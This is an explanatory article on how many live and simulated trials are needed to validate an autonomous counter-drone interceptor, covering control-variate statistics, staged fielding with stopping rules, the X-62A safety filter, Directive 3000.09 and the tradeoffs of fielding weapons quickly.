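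Even a good drone would often fail this test. One that really wins 97% of engagements would have only a 41% chance of winning all 29. Testers can allow for bad luck by permitting a few losses, provided they set the number in advance and fly more trials. They need 46 trials if they allow one loss and 61 if they allow two. The 97% drone would pass the 61-trial test about 72% of the time.

Rare harm is much harder to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that the interceptor hits a friendly aircraft in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 trials without such an accident, which is more than anyone will fly.

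The interceptor's 34 wins in 40 trials don't come close to passing any of these tests. The usual approximation puts its real win rate at 85%, give or take 11 points (1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40) ≈ 0.11). The approximation is slightly off for so small a sample, but it makes it easy to see how much a simulator could help.

### Using the simulator to correct for luck

Forty scenarios drawn at random may happen to be harder or easier than usual. A simulator can help testers find out which.

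Suppose engineers have corrected the simulated camera, and testers fly 40 new trials. The interceptor again wins 34, or 85%. When testers simulate each of the same 40 scenarios once, it wins 32, or 80%. But across 10,000 simulated scenarios drawn in the same way, it wins 86%. The 40 scenarios were apparently harder than average, so the live result of 85% is probably a little low.

The interceptor won 30 of the 32 live trials (93.75%) in scenarios that it won in simulation, and 4 of the 8 (50%) in scenarios that it lost in simulation. Simulated losses make up 20% of the scenarios that testers flew but 14% of the full range. Weighting the two live win rates to match the full range gives an estimated overall live win rate of 0.86 × 93.75% + 0.14 × 50%, or about 87.6%.

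Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. In general, the estimate is

> live average + β × (simulated average over all scenarios − simulated average over the matched ones)

where β sets how strongly to adjust. Here β is 0.9375 − 0.5, or about 0.44, and the formula again gives 87.6%. The simulator can be badly optimistic without spoiling this, because its bias appears in both simulated averages and cancels.

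The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and live results in matched scenarios. Write σ_L and σ_S for the standard deviations of the live and simulated results, and n for the number of matched trials. If there are so many simulated runs that their overall average is effectively known, the variance of the estimate is

> (σ_L² − 2βρσ_Lσ_S + β²σ_S²) / n

The variance is smallest when β = ρσ_L/σ_S, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ_L²/n. Live trials alone have a variance of σ_L²/n, so n matched trials give the same variance as n/(1 − ρ²) unmatched ones.

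With a limited number of simulated runs, k, the gain is smaller. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that ρ² must then be multiplied by k/(k + n). For the interceptor's 40 trials, the results are:

| Correlation | Worth with 1,000 extra simulated runs | Worth with 10,000 | Worth with unlimited runs | Half-width of the interval with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 trials | 40 | 40 | 11 points |
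| 0.5 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 76 | 78 | 78 | 8 points |
| 0.9 | 181 | 207 | 211 | 5 points |

The correlation in the example is about 0.5, so the interval runs from roughly 78% to 97%. The buyer still can't tell whether the interceptor meets its 90% requirement.

### Why more simulated wins add so little

After the first thousand or so, extra simulated runs do little more than make the estimate of the simulator's own average more precise. Without matched trials, there is no way to correct that average, so a million simulated wins would be no better as evidence than 970.

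A correlation of 0.9 is also hard to reach when the result is a win or a loss. Suppose half the scenarios are easy, with a real win rate of 95%, and half are hard, with 75%. Within each half, gusts that nobody can reproduce determine which engagements the interceptor loses. Even a simulator that gave exactly the right win rate for every scenario would then have a correlation of only 0.28 with individual live results, and the 40 trials would be about as informative as 43 without the simulator. Under this method, the simulator's accuracy improves the estimate only where matched trials can confirm it.

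The original simulator was also limited because its 97% win rate produced so few losses. If the real win rate is 85%, the correlation between single simulated runs and live results can't exceed about 0.42, even if every simulated loss matches a live one. Adding the simulated results would then make the 40 live trials as informative as 49 at most.

Distances should correlate better than wins, but a precise average distance is still not a win rate.

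### Results from robots and cars

Luo and colleagues tried the method on real driving, estimating a car's average distance to the nearest other vehicle. They had 138 recordings of a car at intersections, each paired with a simulated reconstruction, and 781 more simulated scenes. Adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 83%, making it as precise as an estimate from 807 recordings alone.

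The correlation between simulated and live results was 0.995, which is very high. The simulator rebuilt each scene from the recorded drive, which must have raised the correlation. With unlimited simulation, the 138 recordings would have been as informative as nearly 14,000 recordings alone, so this is an unusual case in which more simulated runs would have helped.

The same paper reports that simulated trials barely helped in tests of a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how closely it followed speed commands in 200 real trials and added 400 simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by about 0.3%. They then used 50 of the real trials to train a program to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because those 50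 trials no longer counted towards the estimate.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method called prediction-powered inference. It takes the simulated average and adds the average difference between live and simulated results in matched trials. This amounts to setting β to 1. If live and simulated results vary equally, the variance is multiplied by 2(1 − ρ), so the method helps only when the correlation ρ is above 0.5.

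The researchers tested a robot arm that had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them in place. They used 60 matched objects and up to 700 additional simulated ones. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers restricted the second policy to starting positions where it nearly always did well, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the benefit disappeared. They also tried raising the number of simulations to 50,000, but their main method had stopped improving by about 5,000.

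That last failure is a problem for the interceptor's buyer, who also wants a system that nearly always succeeds. Saving 20% to 25% of the live trials is still worthwhile when each one uses up a target drone and takes an afternoon, but the buyer would still have to run most of them on the range.

Badithela and colleagues also argue that their method is more reliable. Its intervals have the stated chance of containing the true average even in small samples. Control-variate intervals don't have that guarantee, and in one of the researchers' tests, these intervals contained the true average less often as simulations were added. With 40 trials, a buyer should probably accept the wider interval.

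### When the correction goes wrong

Both methods assume that testers draw the live scenarios at random from the same range as the simulated ones. Suppose they fly only on calm days, when the simulator is accurate, while a third of the simulated runs have strong gusts. The live trials will reveal no error to correct, so any error the simulator makes in gusts will remain in the estimate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data is often skewed towards interesting or safety-critical situations.

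As in validation, live trials used to tune the simulator must be excluded, or the correlation will look too high. Flights used to improve the policy must be excluded too. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies control variates to policy training that mixes simulated and real experience.

If the interceptor wins all 29 live trials, there are no losses for the simulator to predict, so the correlation between simulated and live results can't be calculated. The simulator therefore can't reduce the number of live trials the zero-loss test requires.

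Both methods estimate only an average, which won't reveal a rare accident, or a tactic that appears in neither the live flights nor the simulated runs.

### Fielding in stages

No affordable amount of testing can rule out rare accidents or new tactics, but the buyer can limit the damage from them by fielding the interceptor gradually. The buyer might start with ten interceptors at one site, in daylight and light winds, with the existing guns still in place and an operator approving each launch. If that went well, interceptors could go to more sites. Later, the operator might stop approving each launch but still be able to call an interceptor back.

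Human approval is a good safeguard against an interceptor chasing the wrong thing, such as a police helicopter or a large bird, but it does little to prevent misses. It also takes time. An attacker flying at 45 metres per second covers 450 metres while an operator spends ten seconds deciding.

Operator approval can also distort the win rate. Suppose 100 attackers come, the operator approves 80 launches, and the interceptor wins 76. It has won 95% of its engagements but stopped only 76% of the attackers. If the operator declined the hard engagements, the 95% doesn't predict how well the interceptor will do once it launches without approval. The buyer should record the declined launches and simulate them.

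Each stage needs a condition for moving on and conditions for stopping. The 46-trial rule could be the condition for moving on, with the interceptor going to more sites if it loses at most one of 46 real engagements. The rule is less rigorous here than it sounds, because the enemy chooses those engagements and may be saving a better tactic for later.

Stopping rules should differ according to what has gone wrong:

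| What monitoring finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The interceptor hits or nearly hits a friendly aircraft or a person | Ground every interceptor and investigate |
| Five or more losses in a block of 20 engagements | Stop expanding, bring the other defences forward and look for a new enemy tactic |
| Real detection distances more than 10% below the simulator's | Retest the camera and correct the simulator |
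| An attacker faster than any in the trials | Retest at the new speed |

An interceptor that still wins 90% of engagements would lose five or more in about 4% of 20-engagement blocks, triggering a false alarm. If its win rate had fallen to 60%, the rule would catch this in about 95% of blocks. If every attacker switched to the tactic that holds its win rate to 40%, the fifth loss would come after about eight engagements on average, and five attackers would have reached the site by then.

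Losses alone do not necessarily justify grounding the interceptor. A drone that stops 60% of attackers is still useful to a site with nothing better, but one that endangers friendly aircraft may be worse than having no drone.

### A safety filter on the X-62A

Engineers can also build some limits into the aircraft. A safety filter checks each command from a pilot or policy and alters any that would take the aircraft outside set limits. In September 2024 engineers tested one on the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the dogfighting program.

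*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains how the filter works. The filter has a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and repeatedly predicts whether the aircraft would stay within its limits if it began that manoeuvre now. While the margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the filter blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, until at the limit the manoeuvre fully replaces the pilot's commands. This is gentler than waiting until the last moment to take over, and it lets the aircraft fly closer to its limits.

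The engineers worked with the Air Force Test Pilot School and completed all 14 test points over five flights. The limits covered g-forces, maximum and minimum altitude, the boundary of a permitted area, and combinations of these. The filter enforced these limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them.

The 14 tests deliberately challenged the filter, so they are stronger evidence than 14 routine flights would be. But if the test points had been a random sample of difficult situations, 14 successes in a row would show only, with 95% confidence, that the filter works in at least 81% of such situations. The filter's mathematical guarantee is stronger but depends on a model of how the aircraft moves. If that model is wrong, the filter could start the backup manoeuvre too late.

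The tests provide no evidence about winning, because the filter supervised a human pilot rather than a learned policy and there was no opponent. A filter may well reduce the number of wins. Suppose the interceptor's filter keeps it at least 30 metres above the ground to protect people below. It could not reach attackers that come in at 20 metres, and an enemy would soon notice. The buyer has to repeat the simulated runs and the live trials with the filter switched on, because the filtered drone is the one that will guard the site.

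### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets American policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version was still the most recent in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, so a buyer must check whether a newer text has replaced the duties described here.

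The 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the whole system realistically. They must show that it works as expected against adversaries who adapt, that it keeps its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects. After a software change, they must test again to confirm that critical safety features still work.

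These duties are sensible and cover most of the ways 970 simulated wins could mislead. But the directive sets no minimum number of trials, confidence level or rule for weighing simulated results against live ones. A program could therefore claim to have tested against adaptive adversaries after a single afternoon of red-team testing.

The directive also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the operating environment or the expected countermeasures can trigger a new review. The interceptor might be exempt from these reviews. Breaking Defense explains that some defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt, including those that protect occupied sites from sudden or mass attacks. The testing duties would still apply. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, so its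 effect depends on how well people carry out the tests and reviews.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write the policy's review process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). It would require systems to give operators adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That record could be very useful for staged fielding, since a near miss at one site might ground the same model of drone at another before anyone got hurt. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

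### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft show how these decisions can overlap. In June 2026 the service awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and Anduril for the FQ-44. It wants more than 150 of these uncrewed jets by the end of the decade. D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* that the awards came months early, which the Air Force explained by saying that both aircraft had already met rigorous mission requirements and were ready for full-scale manufacturing.

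Anduril's aircraft fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert in July, and General Atomics' aircraft did the same in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). In December, both aircraft are due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag, which the Air Force describes as part of their continued validation.

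| Step | Public evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Production contracts, June | The Air Force's statement that both aircraft met mission requirements | Which requirements, how testers measured them and with which autonomy software |
| Anduril missile shot, July | A real launch from under the wing at a digital target | Whether the aircraft could find and defeat a real opponent |
| General Atomics missile shot, November | A real launch from an internal weapons bay at a digital target | The same |
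| Emerald Flag, planned for December | None yet | What result would count as a failure |

The missile shots could show that a missile leaves the aircraft safely, which matters for a weapon released from an internal bay. But because the target was digital, the shots did not test finding an aircraft that was hiding, jamming or turning away, or hitting one with a missile.

The shots also came after the Air Force awarded the production contracts, so they can't have been part of the evidence for that decision. The Air Force may have had plenty of other evidence in June. It has published no win rate, simulated or live, and won't discuss the test plans or desired outcomes for Emerald Flag in advance, promising only "limited details" afterwards. Without a standard published beforehand, outsiders will have trouble telling whether a successful exercise also validated the system.

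The Air Force has a reasonable defence for building the aircraft before the software that will fly it in combat is finished. It buys the autonomy software under separate contracts and expects to update it often, so an airframe with the right range, payload and engine can be worth building first. But this defence doesn't extend to fielding the aircraft, and having a large fleet already built will make it harder to say that the software isn't ready.

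### The cost of waiting and the cost of haste

People may die while testing continues. Suppose 20 drones a week attack the site the interceptor is meant to defend, and the existing guns stop 60% of them, so eight get through. An interceptor with a true win rate of 85% would miss its 90% requirement, but only three drones a week would get through. If ten weeks of extra trials delayed its fielding, 50 more drones would get through than if it had been fielded at the start.

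The 90% requirement can be the wrong test for an urgent decision. The buyer should also compare the interceptor with the site's current defenses. If the guns stay and fire at whatever the interceptor misses, an interceptor that wins only half its engagements would still cut the number getting through from eight to four, provided the guns stop the same share of their targets as before.

The Pentagon has made speed a priority for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy". A memo the following month aimed to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

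Delay also means losing chances to learn. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. The paper is a little inconsistent about how autonomous those systems are, since it also says that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy on the drone itself. This doesn't undermine its main point, that some things about an enemy can only be learned by meeting it in combat. But CSIS recommends experimenting now in training and exercises that the United States controls, with systematic evaluation. This supports running more live trials sooner, rather than skipping them.

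The strongest argument against fielding a system too quickly is that a win rate doesn't measure some of the harms it could cause. In a letter to Hegseth about the planned update to Directive 3000.09, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An ally might respond to such an incident by restricting American bases or flights on its territory. Adversaries would then have a reason to cause one deliberately by manipulating a weapon that the military had fielded too quickly.

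A missed attacker usually results in one hit on the site, but an interceptor lured into a passenger aircraft could kill far more people and end the use of interceptors across the country. More wins wouldn't compensate for that, and 40 trials without an accident are still consistent with an accident rate as high as 7%.

The case for early fielding is strong at a site under attack every night if the interceptor supplements the guns, stays inside a small area closed to other aircraft, and needs an operator's approval to launch. Those limits make the worst accidents unlikely even if the win rate is lower than expected. At a base beside a civilian airport, one mistaken launch could bring down an airliner, while ten more weeks of testing would do almost no harm because the base might see only one hostile drone a year.
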